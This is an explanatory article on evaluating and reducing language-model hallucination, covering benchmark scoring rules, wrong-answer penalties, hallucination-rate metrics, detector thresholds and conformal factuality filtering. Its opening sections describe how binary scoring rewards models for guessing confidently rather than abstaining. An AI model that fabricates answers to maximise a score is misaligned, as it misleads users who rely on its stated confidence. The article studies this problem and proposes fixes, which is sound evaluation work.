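Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors, and judge the result with benchmarks. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess that is right with probability *p* earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Even a randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a model maximizes its expected score by never abstaining.

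Kalai and colleagues checked the scoring of ten widely used benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues doubt that another specialized hallucination test would help much, because a model that does well on it by abstaining would still lose points on all the other benchmarks.

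### A penalty for wrong answers

They propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, where *t* is how confident the model should be before it answers. By answering, a model that is right with probability *p* earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, which doesn't match its own formula.)

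For example, a model might face 50 questions on which it has a 95% chance of being right, 30 with a 60% chance and 20 with a 10% chance. These are its expected scores for three ways of taking the test:

| Which questions it answers | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 67.5 | 32.5 | **67.5** | 35 | −225 |
| The 80 with at least a 60% chance | 65.5 | 14.5 | 65.5 | **51** | −65 |
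| The 50 with a 95% chance | 47.5 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 45 | **25** |

Each penalty favors a different strategy, although the model's knowledge is the same in every row. Skipping the 20 questions it is unlikely to get right loses only 2 right answers and avoids 18 wrong ones, but it lowers the model's score on a benchmark that doesn't penalize wrong answers.

Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers, and hallucination researchers have also used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the confidence threshold above which a guess is worth making, and that the penalty should be built into the benchmarks developers already compete on. If the prompt doesn't state the threshold, a cautious model and a bold one can score differently just because one model's tendency to guess happens to suit the penalty, which is little evidence of which model is better.

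### Objections to the penalty

The rule only works if a model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy. A model that assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time will still answer at a threshold of 75%, and will lose 0.6 points per question on average. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking this match by running the same questions at several thresholds. At a threshold of 90%, for example, fewer than one in ten of the answers the model gives should be wrong. A model could pass this test by answering only the easiest question, so the number of questions it answers matters too.

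The right threshold is also hard to choose. Someone looking for the name of a half-remembered film may welcome a guess with a 30% chance of being right, while a nurse checking a dose would not. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty depends on the harm a mistake would do, which differs between users, but argue that even an arbitrary threshold is fair if the prompt states it. That is a good defence of the rule for comparing models, but a product team still has to pick a threshold that suits its users.

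A more serious gap is the lack of an experiment measuring how much of today's hallucination comes from the usual scoring. Kalai and colleagues show that this scoring rewards guessing, but measuring its effect would require training the same model under both scoring rules and comparing the results. Many users may also prefer a model that always answers, which would give developers a reason to encourage guessing regardless of what the benchmarks reward.

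The rule has only three outcomes, and answers don't always fit them. "Sometime in the autumn" is a true and fairly useful answer to the birthday question, but a strict grader would give it no credit. Kalai and colleagues call their scheme a "false trichotomy" but defend it as an improvement on two outcomes. They also say that search doesn't remove the problem, because grading still rewards guessing whenever a search finds nothing conclusive.

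### SimpleQA and its corrected version

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions. Its grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which separates refusals from mistakes. Google DeepMind published a corrected version, SimpleQA Verified, in 2025. It removed near-duplicates, dealt with wrong reference answers and balanced the topics, leaving 1,000 questions.

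Both benchmarks sum up a model's results with an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions it gets right and the share of its attempts that are right. This simplifies to

F = 2 × correct answers / (all questions + attempted questions)

Attempting one more question adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever *p* is greater than F/2. In the example above, F is 0.68 for answering everything, 0.73 for skipping the 20 questions the model is least likely to get right, and 0.63 for answering only the 50 it is most likely to get right. The F-score therefore rewards some abstention, but the probability above which guessing raises the score is much lower for a weak model than for a strong one. With an F of 0.3, a model gains from any guess with more than a 15% chance of being right.

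Errors in the reference answers matter more when wrong answers lose points. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97 out of 100 with no penalty, 94 with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, and 70 with a penalty of 9. A team planning to use a large penalty should check the reference answers to the questions its best models appear to get wrong.

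### How AA-Omniscience counts hallucinations

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of short questions called AA-Omniscience. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version covers 42 topics with 3,000 questions, half as many as the original, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy or were already public. Models answer without web search or other tools, and GPT-5.6 Luna grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

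The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which amounts to the penalty rule with a threshold of 50%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also reports a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

This formula excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of answers that are wrong.

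The two models in the opening example are real. The bolder one is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and the more cautious one is Google's Gemini 4 Carbon:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

For Fable, Artificial Analysis gives an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so the model must be wrong on 68 − 46 = 22% of questions. That is 22 of the 32 points it doesn't get right, or 69%. For Carbon, the published figures are the hallucination rate and the net score, and the other columns follow from the definitions. (All of them are rounded, so Carbon's shares add up to 101%.)

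The better model depends on the penalty for mistakes. Fable leads by 68 to 59 with no penalty, and Carbon leads by 54 to 46 with a penalty of 1 point. With a penalty of 9, Carbon still scores about 14 and Fable drops to −130. They tie at a penalty of roughly 0.53, which corresponds to wanting an answer only when the model is at least 35% sure. Carbon is the better choice for teams with a higher threshold, and Fable for those with a lower one. This assumes that both models behave the same way under every penalty, but Fable might abstain far more if the prompt stated the 9-point penalty.

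Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It isn't among the top three on net score, so it can't score above Fable's 46, and its accuracy must be below about 49%, at least 19 points lower than Fable's. A model with modest accuracy can still have a low hallucination rate if it declines nearly every question it would otherwise get wrong. Argon fails to give a full, correct answer to more than half the questions, but it gives wrong answers to only around 2% or 3% of all questions.

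A very weak model can do the same. On an older version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest rate, 1%. The model is too small to have stored many obscure facts, so it presumably declined to answer almost every question.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, which gives a rate of 10/40, or 25%. If its developer then trains it to answer 20 of the declined questions correctly, it declines only 10, and the rate rises to 10/20, or 50%, even though the model makes no new mistakes. A team that tracks this rate across versions should also track the share of all questions answered wrongly, which stays at 10% in this example.

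This property also affects the company's overall Intelligence Index, in which accuracy counts for 10% and the share of failures that are not hallucinations (1 minus the hallucination rate) counts for 5%. If Fable learned the answers to another 1% of the questions, all previously declined, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose about 0.11 for its higher hallucination rate. Even so, the index is one of the better-known rankings, and it now gives some credit for abstaining, which is roughly what Kalai and colleagues asked for.

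The older version of the test has a similar pair in Fable and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at its maximum effort setting, against 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. Fable's rate works out at about 73%. The two models were closer in the share of all questions they got wrong, which was about 24% for Fable and 19% for Astra. The estimate for Astra combines its 51% rate with the net score of 44 that the company gave for the high effort setting, so it assumes that the rate was much the same at that setting.

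A penalty of 1 point is still fairly lenient. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Within days, it ranked Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview first on net score, even though the model's hallucination rate was 88%. The model gave enough correct answers to offset the points it lost by guessing nearly every time.

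### Precision and recall in long texts

A model rarely writes "I don't know" in a report or a biography. It can instead leave out facts it is unsure of, and the usual scores for long texts don't count these omissions. Factual precision, the share of a text's claims that the evidence supports, depends only on what the text contains. Measuring omissions requires a list of facts that the text should include. Factual recall is the share of those facts that the text covers.

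Suppose the newsroom's editors list 25 facts that a summary of an inquiry report should contain. One model writes a summary with 20 claims, of which 16 are right. The developer then tells it to leave out anything doubtful, and it drops ten claims, three of them wrong. If each correct claim covers one fact on the list, the scores are:

| Summary | Right | Wrong | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
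| 20 claims | 16 | 4 | 80% | 64% | 0.71 |
| 10 claims | 9 | 1 | 90% | 36% | 0.51 |

Precision rises by 10 points because the model writes less, but the summary loses nearly half of its correct information. A model that wrote only "The inquiry has published its report" would have perfect precision. Still, an editor who has to correct every mistake before publication may prefer a shorter summary with one error and some gaps to a longer one with four errors, so it is better to report both precision and recall than only their F1.

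LongFact's scoring method estimates recall without a list of facts. It divides the number of supported claims by a target number, and a text that reaches the target gets full marks. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) objects that a target based on how many claims a group of models typically makes depends on which models are tested. The score also doesn't depend on which facts a text contains, so a biography of Marie Curie could reach the target without mentioning radioactivity.

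They instead build the list from outside sources. Their program retrieves documents about the question, has a language model split them into single facts, and merges duplicates. A model judge then checks which of these facts the answer covers, and whether the documents support each claim the answer makes. They tested six models on 183 biographies, 200 LongFact prompts and 200 prompts from LongForm, a collection of varied writing requests. These are the results for two of the models, in percent:

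| Model | Biographies: precision / recall | LongFact: precision / recall | LongForm: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3 / 9.1 | 38.6 / 42.6 | 33.4 / 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1 / 10.9 | 28.6 / 44.4 | 24.5 / 8.3 |

On LongFact, Gemini made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o-mini about 38. Gemini's recall was less than 2 points higher and its precision was 10 points lower, so writing more is a poor way to cover the right facts.

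Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do substantially better on precision than on recall. This holds for the biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models have higher recall than precision.

The absolute figures also need caution. A precision of 13% would mean that seven out of eight claims in GPT-4o-mini's biographies lack support, whereas Zhao and colleagues' checker accepted at least 90% of the claims in biographies by the larger GPT-4o. A difference in quality between the two models can't explain a gap that large. The likelier reason is that few documents were retrieved, and a true claim counts against the model if those documents don't mention it. This fits with the fact that most of the failed claims were unsupported rather than contradicted. The figures are useful for comparing models checked against the same documents, but they don't measure how much of the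 text is true.

### Giving important facts more weight

A list of 25 facts will mix essential ones with minor ones. Jafari and colleagues have a model judge rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. They rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combine them:

importance = α × relevance + β × salience

weighted recall = total importance of the covered facts / total importance of all the facts

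The constants α and β set how much each rating counts. Suppose both are 0.5 and the list has three facts: a final injury count (importance 1), the date the inquiry opened (0.375) and the name of its secretary (0.125). A summary with the date and the name but no injury count has a recall of 67% and a weighted recall of 33%. For a summary with only the injury count, the figures are reversed. Jafari and colleagues report that models generally cover highly important facts better than the full set, so unweighted recall somewhat understates how useful their answers are.

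In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual scores change when the most important fact in an answer is missing or wrong. They had GPT-4o write paragraph-length answers to 6,733 questions and then alter each answer in two ways. For example, the original answer to a question about which tribe Geronimo led begins by placing him in the Apache tribe. One altered version omits that sentence, and the other replaces "Apache" with "Sioux".

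They then had GPT-4o label each claim as vital, okay or less important, and did the same with a list of facts drawn from reference documents. These are the average scores, in percent, for questions with a single answer:

| Score | Original answer | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (precision on all claims) | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Precision on vital claims | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
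| Recall of all listed facts | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Recall of vital facts | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |

FActScore falls by only 6 points when the answer to the question is wrong, because the other claims in the paragraph outweigh it, and it doesn't change when the answer is missing. Precision on vital claims falls by 24 points for a wrong answer but doesn't fall for a missing one. When the answer is missing, only the recall scores fall noticeably, and recall of vital facts falls the most.

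For open-ended requests, such as a biography, the deletions cut the average answer from 29 claims to 20. They removed other facts along with the key one, which must account for some of the drop in recall. FActScore still stayed at 83.6%, which shows even more clearly that it does not detect omissions. GPT-4o wrote, altered and judged the answers, and a different judge might classify different claims as vital.

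Importance is harder to define for open-ended requests, where it isn't obvious whether a person's birthplace matters more than a prize. GPT-4o labelled about ten facts as vital for each request. Wanner and colleagues found that 87% of the original answers missed at least one vital fact, compared with 91% of the answers with the key fact removed. An all-or-nothing rule is therefore almost useless with a list that long, but it could work well with only two or three vital facts per text.

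In its version of a benchmark by the legal AI company Harvey, Artificial Analysis gives a document credit only if it meets every criterion on a checklist and contains no material hallucination. A model can't score well by leaving things out, because a missing item also fails the checklist. But a document with one flaw scores the same as a worthless one, so this all-or-nothing rule is better for deciding whether a model is ready for use than for tracking gradual improvement.

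A practical compromise for the newsroom is to have an editor mark three facts in each report as vital before anyone reads the models' summaries. An editor who had already read the summaries would probably favour facts the models had included. The newsroom can then report separately the share of claims that are wrong, the share of vital facts that are missing, and the share of the longer list that the summary covers.

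### How much of a difference is chance

Any score from a limited number of prompts is partly luck. If a model hallucinates in 20% of its responses to 500 independent prompts, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 500) = 0.035

or about 3.5 percentage points either way, so the true rate probably lies between 16.5% and 23.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts. On the 3,000 questions of AA-Omniscience, the margin for a net score like Fable's is about 3 points. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Fable by 48 to 46, which on these figures alone could be luck.

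Two models can be compared more precisely when they answer the same prompts, because the prompts that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between their scores. For example, one model might hallucinate on 100 of the 500 prompts and the other on 80. If the scores came from separate sets of prompts, the difference of 4 points would have a margin of about 4.8 points and could easily be chance. If they came from the same prompts and the models shared 60 failures, the first model would fail alone on 40 prompts and the second on 20. The margin would then shrink to about 3.0 points, and the difference would probably be real. Teams should therefore keep the result for every prompt, not just the totals.

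Claims from the same response need more care because their errors tend to occur together. If a model confuses a scientist with someone of the same name, it may get her birthplace, university and prizes wrong in one biography. The errors found by checking 25 claims in that biography would then stem from a single confusion.

A standard correction divides the number of claims by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

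where *m* is the number of claims per response and *r* is the correlation between the errors of two claims in the same response. Suppose the 20% comes from 500 claims in 20 biographies, with 25 claims each and a correlation of 0.2. The divisor is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8, so the 500 claims are worth only about 86 independent ones, and the margin grows from 3.5 points to 8.4.

A team can avoid estimating the correlation by resampling whole responses. A program draws 20 biographies at random from the 20, allowing repeats, calculates the hallucination rate for that draw, and does this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the margin of error. With as few as 20 responses, this margin tends to be slightly too narrow.

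The team also has to choose between pooling all the claims and averaging the error rates of individual responses. If one biography has 20 wrong claims out of 40 and another has none out of 10, the pooled rate is 40% and the average is 25%. Pooling is better for estimating how many false claims are in circulation, and averaging for estimating how many errors a typical reader sees.

In the newsroom's test, the independent unit is the report. Its 30 reports might yield 600 claims for each model, but labelling another 20 claims from the same summaries would add little information. The editors would learn more by using that time to label claims from a summary of a 31st report.

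## Setting the threshold of a hallucination detector

Someone has to decide which detector scores should trigger an action, and whether to flag the text for the reader, remove it or send it to a person.

Detectors get their scores from different kinds of information:

- **The text and its source.** The detector checks whether the source supports each sentence. AlignScore, one of the detectors that Huang and Lane tested, splits the source into chunks and compares every sentence with every chunk. This works on text from any model, but it needs a source.
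- **Repeated samples.** SelfCheckGPT and similar detectors compare several answers from the same model. This needs no source, but it costs several extra answers and misses errors the model makes every time.
- **The model's internal states.** The detector uses activations, attention patterns or word probabilities from the model that wrote the text. It needs access to that model's internals, which companies that sell access to a model rarely provide.

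A model judge that answers only "hallucinated" or "not hallucinated" has no threshold to adjust. A team can ask it for a number instead. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, had language models rate claims in biographies, and numeric ratings consistently worked better than yes-or-no ones. Averaging several ratings of the same claim also helped. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who built TRIVIA+.)

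### From costs to a threshold

Suppose the score is the probability *p* that a sentence is wrong. A false alarm costs *F*, and missing an error costs *M* more than catching it. Flagging the sentence then costs (1 − *p*) × *F* on average, and passing it costs *p* × *M*, so flagging is cheaper when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If an editor needs 3 minutes to check a sentence and an hour to deal with an error after publication, *F* is 3 and *M* is 57. The newsroom should flag any sentence with more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

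Many scores are not probabilities, and a score of 0.9 may go with a 40% chance of error. The team can then try several thresholds on its validation set and add up the costs. In this invented example, 50 of 500 validation sentences are wrong and every flag takes 3 minutes to check:

| Flag scores above | Errors caught | False alarms | F1 | Total minutes if a missed error takes 60 | Total minutes if it takes 6 |
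|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 5 | 0.53 | 1,875 | **255** |
| 0.5 | 35 | 45 | **0.54** | 1,140 | 330 |
| 0.2 | 46 | 180 | 0.33 | **918** | 702 |

The threshold with the best F1 does not minimize expected loss in either case. F1 implicitly weights missed errors against false alarms, and the weighting depends on how good the detector is. Flagging one more sentence raises F1 if the sentence's chance of being wrong is more than half the current F1, the same rule that applies to guesses under SimpleQA's F-score. To maximize F1, a detector whose best F1 is 0.35 should therefore flag every sentence with more than about a 17% chance of being wrong, which treats a missed error as about five times as bad as a false alarm. For a detector with an F1 of 0.9, the two are weighted almost equally.

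Chen and colleagues chose the thresholds for SelfCheckGPT and their fine-tuned Mistral-7B that maximized F1 on the test data, and they acknowledge that the resulting scores may be optimistic. The yes-or-no judges had no threshold to tune, so they got no such advantage. SelfCheckGPT ranked answers so poorly that flagging nearly all of them gave the best F1, which helps explain why it flagged most of RAGTruth's correct answers.

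A detector needs a higher threshold for removing a sentence automatically than for asking a person to check it. If losing a true sentence is as bad as 10 minutes of extra work, and letting a hallucination through is as bad as 60, then a sentence with probability *p* of being hallucinated has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − *p*) minutes if removed and 60 × *p* minutes if passed. A check takes 3 minutes. The expected loss is lowest when the detector passes sentences with *p* below 5%, removes those above 70% and sends the rest to an editor.

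*Calibration Is Not Verification* (Rahali, Wang and Liu, 2026) describes a system with the same three options. In its experiments, though, claims in the middle group stayed in the text unchecked, so only the removal threshold affected the results.

### When errors are rarer in use

A threshold that works on the validation set can produce mostly false alarms in use, because errors are often far more common in datasets than in everyday output. For example, when Chen and colleagues ran a Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge on RAGTruth's questions, its accuracy was 0.806 and its recall 0.856, but its precision was 0.482, meaning just over half of its flags were false alarms.

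These three numbers are enough to recover the prevalence, π. The judge misses 0.144π of all answers. It correctly flags 0.856π, and at a precision of 0.482 this comes with 0.856π × 0.518/0.482 = 0.920π false alarms. Together these mistakes make up the 19.4% of answers it gets wrong:

0.144π + 0.920π = 0.194, so π = 0.182

About 18.2% of the answers are hallucinated. False alarms make up 0.920 × 0.182 = 16.8% of all answers, or 20.5% of the correct ones.

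If the judge keeps the same recall and false alarm rate, its precision at any other prevalence is

precision = 0.856π / (0.856π + 0.205 × (1 − π))

| Per 1,000 outputs | Hallucinated | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth's test questions | 182 | 156 | 168 | 48% |
| 3% hallucinated | 30 | 26 | 199 | 11% |
| 1% hallucinated | 10 | 9 | 203 | 4% |

At 3%, automatically removing the flagged answers would delete 199 good answers along with 26 bad ones. The flags could still help a human reviewer, who would find most of the errors by reading 225 answers instead of 1,000.

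The hallucination rate can differ even within one dataset. Chen and colleagues report a rate of 29.1% for RAGTruth's questions as a whole and 18.2% for the test set, and they cite such differences as their reason for setting thresholds on the test data.

If the scores are probabilities, a team can correct them for the new prevalence by converting them to odds:

odds in use = odds on the validation set × (odds of an error in use / odds of an error on the validation set)

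When the error rate falls from 18.2% in the validation set to 3% in use, the odds that a sentence contains an error are multiplied by 0.139, so a 50% chance of error on the validation set becomes 12% in use. A newsroom that wants to flag sentences with more than a 5% chance of error in use should set the threshold at 27% on the validation scale. This works only if errors are less frequent in use but otherwise similar. If the remaining errors are also subtler, recall will fall too.

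The team still needs to know how common errors are in use. It could estimate this from the share of outputs the judge flags, but a small mistake in the false alarm rate would make the estimate badly wrong. If the judge flags 22.5% of outputs, a false alarm rate of 20.5% implies that 3% of outputs contain errors, while a rate of 22% implies that less than 1% do. Labelling a few hundred randomly chosen outputs by hand is more reliable.

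### Tuning on too few examples

A prompt can act as a threshold, since its wording affects how readily a judge flags text. Huang and Lane's prompt optimization, which had only five validation examples for each combination of dataset and task, shows what can go wrong. These are the word-level F1 scores of their GPT-5-mini detector:

| Task | Original prompt | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 0.402 | 0.364 |
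| Biographies | 0.525 | 0.476 |
| Questions with a source | 0.603 | 0.636 |
| Text from data | 0.528 | 0.536 |
| Summaries | 0.495 | 0.532 |
| Translation | 0.435 | 0.437 |

Fitting the prompt too closely to these few examples seems to have acted much like lowering a threshold, since recall rose on all nine collections and precision fell on six. On the oldest set of summaries this was worthwhile, because recall rose from 0.61 to 0.76 and precision fell only from 0.55 to 0.51. On the short answers of Mu-SHROOM, recall was already 0.94 and could hardly rise, while precision fell from 0.55 to 0.41. Mu-SHROOM accounts for the whole loss on open questions, since the score on the other such collection rose slightly.

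The damage also depends on the unit of scoring. When scored by sentence, the optimized prompt did slightly better than the original on average (0.705 against 0.691) and almost as well on open questions. It seems to have marked more words in sentences that the original prompt had already flagged, which would hardly matter to an editor who rereads whole sentences.

Optimization had the opposite effect on a smaller model, Olmo3-7B-Think, raising its score from 0.539 to 0.790 on questions with a source but lowering it from 0.495 to 0.360 on text generated from data. The gain may have come from the optimized prompt making the model flag less, rather than from better detection. Huang and Lane average F1 over outputs, and a clean output appears to score 1 when the detector marks nothing. About 82% of RAGTruth's test answers are clean, so a detector that never flagged anything would score about 0.82.

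The number of errors in a validation set matters more than its size. If the set has 30 hallucinated examples and the detector catches 80% of them, the margin of error on recall is 14 points either way. With 150 hallucinated examples, it is about 6 points. It therefore makes sense to collect extra natural errors for the validation set and correct for prevalence afterwards.

### A threshold with a guarantee

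Choosing a threshold by cost does not guarantee how often the remaining text will be entirely correct. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) provides such a guarantee by adapting conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out examples to put a limit on how often a system is wrong. The adapted method, conformal factuality, deletes doubtful claims from a text. Its scores are reversed, so a high score means that a claim is probably true.

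1. **Score each claim.** A program splits every validation output into claims and scores them, for example by how often each claim recurs in five other answers from the same model.
2. **Find each output's own threshold.** This is the lowest threshold at which all the claims it keeps are true, so it lies just above the highest-scoring false claim. An output with no false claims gets the lowest possible threshold.
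3. **Sort these thresholds from lowest to highest.** With *n* outputs and an allowed error level *a*, take number ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *a*)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 100 outputs and an error level of 10%, 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, so it is the 91st.
4. **Apply that threshold to new outputs.** Delete every claim with a lower score and join the rest into a text.

With invented scores, the paragraph about Marie Curie might look like this:

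| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Warsaw | 0.97 | Yes |
| Born in 1867 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Shared the 1903 prize with her husband | 0.93 | Yes |
| Won a second prize in 1911 | 0.90 | Yes |
| The 1911 prize was in Physics | 0.62 | No |
| Pierre died in a road accident | 0.58 | Yes |
| Pierre died in 1908 | 0.41 | No |

The paragraph's own threshold is just above 0.62, which removes both errors and one true claim. If the 91st threshold in the sorted list is 0.94, a new paragraph with the same scores would keep only the claims about Curie's place and year of birth.

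The guarantee is

P(every kept claim is true) ≥ 1 − *a*

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new output is exchangeable with the validation outputs, meaning that nobody could tell it apart from them once they were shuffled together, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined order. The chance that it is no higher than the 91st validation threshold is therefore 91/101, or 90.1%. The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but the method then has to delete more.

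The 90% is an average over validation sets as well as new outputs. For a particular set of 100 outputs, the true rate is typically about 3 points above or below 90%, and for a set of 30, about 5 points. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) uses 30 calibration examples, so a target of 90% selects the 28th threshold and a target of 95% selects the 30th. At 95%, a single output determines how much the system deletes, and one wrong label in that output could change the result. With fewer than 19 outputs, the system can guarantee 95% only by deleting everything.

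"True" also means true according to the labels. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 outputs per dataset themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier crowdsourced labels, and they counted subjective statements as correct.

### How much text survives

Mohri and Hashimoto filtered claims out of biographies written by GPT-4, raising the share of biographies without a false claim from about 25% to 80% while keeping around half the claims. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter removed his date of birth and award nominations but kept information about his newspaper, books and teaching.

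Later tests of the same basic method were much less encouraging. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, compared it with their own version, MACI. These are the shares of claims that each method kept:

| Method | Texts | 80% target | 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic method | Biographies | 2% | 1% |
| MACI | Biographies | 43% | 25% |
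| Basic method | Medical answers | 6% | 2% |
| MACI | Medical answers | 71% | 50% |
| Basic method | Answers to experts' questions | 13% | 13% |
| MACI | Answers to experts' questions | 45% | 15% |

The 2% figure is hard to reconcile with Mohri and Hashimoto's figure of half, since both are for biographies at a target of 80%. The outputs and labels came from different sources, and the scores may have differed too. A team should measure retention on its own texts before relying on either figure.

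The basic method can delete so much because each output's threshold depends only on its highest-scoring false claim. If more than a tenth of the validation outputs contain a false claim with a near-perfect score, a 90% target puts the threshold above the scores of almost all true claims as well.

MACI reduces this problem by considering the kept claims together. It sorts an output's claims from most to least likely to be true and computes a running product of their probabilities. For claims at 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90, the running products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.83. MACI keeps claims until the product falls below a threshold, which it sets on validation data as before. Noh and colleagues also combine scores from three language models and set a separate threshold for each group of texts. With one threshold for all medical answers and a target of 80%, the basic method reached 84% on the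 group with the lowest risk of false claims and 73% on the group with the highest. MACI came within about one percentage point of the target on both groups.

Rahali and colleagues score a claim by how many different models agree with it. At a 90% target, this method kept 37.3% of the supported claims in medical answers but only 3.1% of those in biographies. Several models can share a misconception, which gives a false claim a high score, while a correct detail that only one model mentions gets a low score. Setting the threshold more carefully can't fix either problem, because the scores rank some false claims above true ones.

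An empty answer counts as a success under the guarantee, since it contains no false claims. Across the targets Rahali and colleagues tested, 30% to 75% of the filtered biographies were empty. Reports of such methods should therefore include the share of true claims kept and the share of empty answers. Filtering can also remove useful details even when the ranking is almost correct. In an image-description example from *IntroConformal* (2026), the system deletes a true statement about a wine glass because its score of 0.927 is below the threshold of 0.940.

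### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee no longer holds if new outputs differ from the validation outputs. Chen, Chen and colleagues set thresholds with claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to outputs from smaller open models. The share of fully correct outputs could fall below the target, and it dropped especially far on mathematics problems. They also tested replacing some of the true claims with plausible false ones, and the share of correct outputs fell sharply. Adding similar false claims to the validation data restored the share, but only by leaving many more outputs empty.

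Noh and colleagues deliberately set MACI's thresholds on easier medical questions and tested them on harder ones. At a target of 90%, the three risk groups reached 82% to 88%. Giving more weight to validation examples that resembled the harder questions raised these figures to between 89% and 94%. Retention in the middle group fell from 55% to 27% after this correction, although Noh and colleagues describe retention as comparable. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar correction, based on how close the prompts are in meaning.

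Deleting claims one by one also assumes that the remaining text still makes sense. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that this assumption may hold for a biography but not for an argument, where each step relies on earlier ones. It describes an earlier method that maps how claims depend on each other and keeps a claim only together with its support. This requires a correct map, which may not be available in practice. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids deletion by using the validation data to adjust how the model generates its answers.

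The newsroom doesn't have to delete anything either. It could leave claims above the threshold unmarked and have editors check the rest, in which case the guarantee applies to the unmarked claims. To calibrate the threshold, it would need to label summaries of new reports, because it used its first 30 to choose the model, and the model, prompt and scoring method must be fixed before calibration. If a quarter of the true claims pass, editors have to check about 15 of the true claims in a summary that has 20, and if only 3% pass, they have to check nearly all of them. A 90% target also allows one summary in ten to contain an error among the unmarked claims, which may be too many for a newspaper that has to print a correction for each.

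## Selecting and training models with the dataset

A detector catches errors only after the model has made them. A developer can also use the labelled data to choose a model that makes fewer errors, or to train one.

Developers usually have many versions of a system to choose from. A training run saves many checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different stages. Developers may also have several prompt wordings and, if the system looks up documents, several settings for how many passages to retrieve.

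### Why the best score is too good

Suppose a developer measures 20 checkpoints on 500 prompts each, and every checkpoint truly hallucinates on 20% of prompts. Chance typically moves each measurement by about 1.8 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of 20 measurements falls on average 1.87 standard errors below the true rate:

20% − 1.87 × 1.79% = 16.7%

The developer would report an improvement of 3.3 points that doesn't exist. This selection bias grows with the number of options and shrinks with the number of prompts:

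| Options compared | Apparent best on 500 prompts | Apparent best on 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.9% | 19.0% |
| 20 | 16.7% | 18.3% |
| 60 | 15.9% | 17.9% |

Four checkpoints, five prompts and three retrieval settings are enough to give 60 options. The bias is usually smaller than in the table, because checkpoints from one run tend to fail on the same prompts. If the correlation between their errors is 0.75, the bias halves, and the best of 20 appears to have a rate of 18.3%.

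Selection is still worthwhile when the options differ in their true rates. If the true rates of the 20 checkpoints vary around 20% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the checkpoint with the lowest measured rate will measure about 15% and have a true rate of about 17%. Its true advantage over the average checkpoint is therefore about 3 points, a little over half of the 5 points measured.

The developer has to measure the selected model's true hallucination rate in a single run on a test set not used for training or selection, and can't switch to the runner-up after seeing the result.

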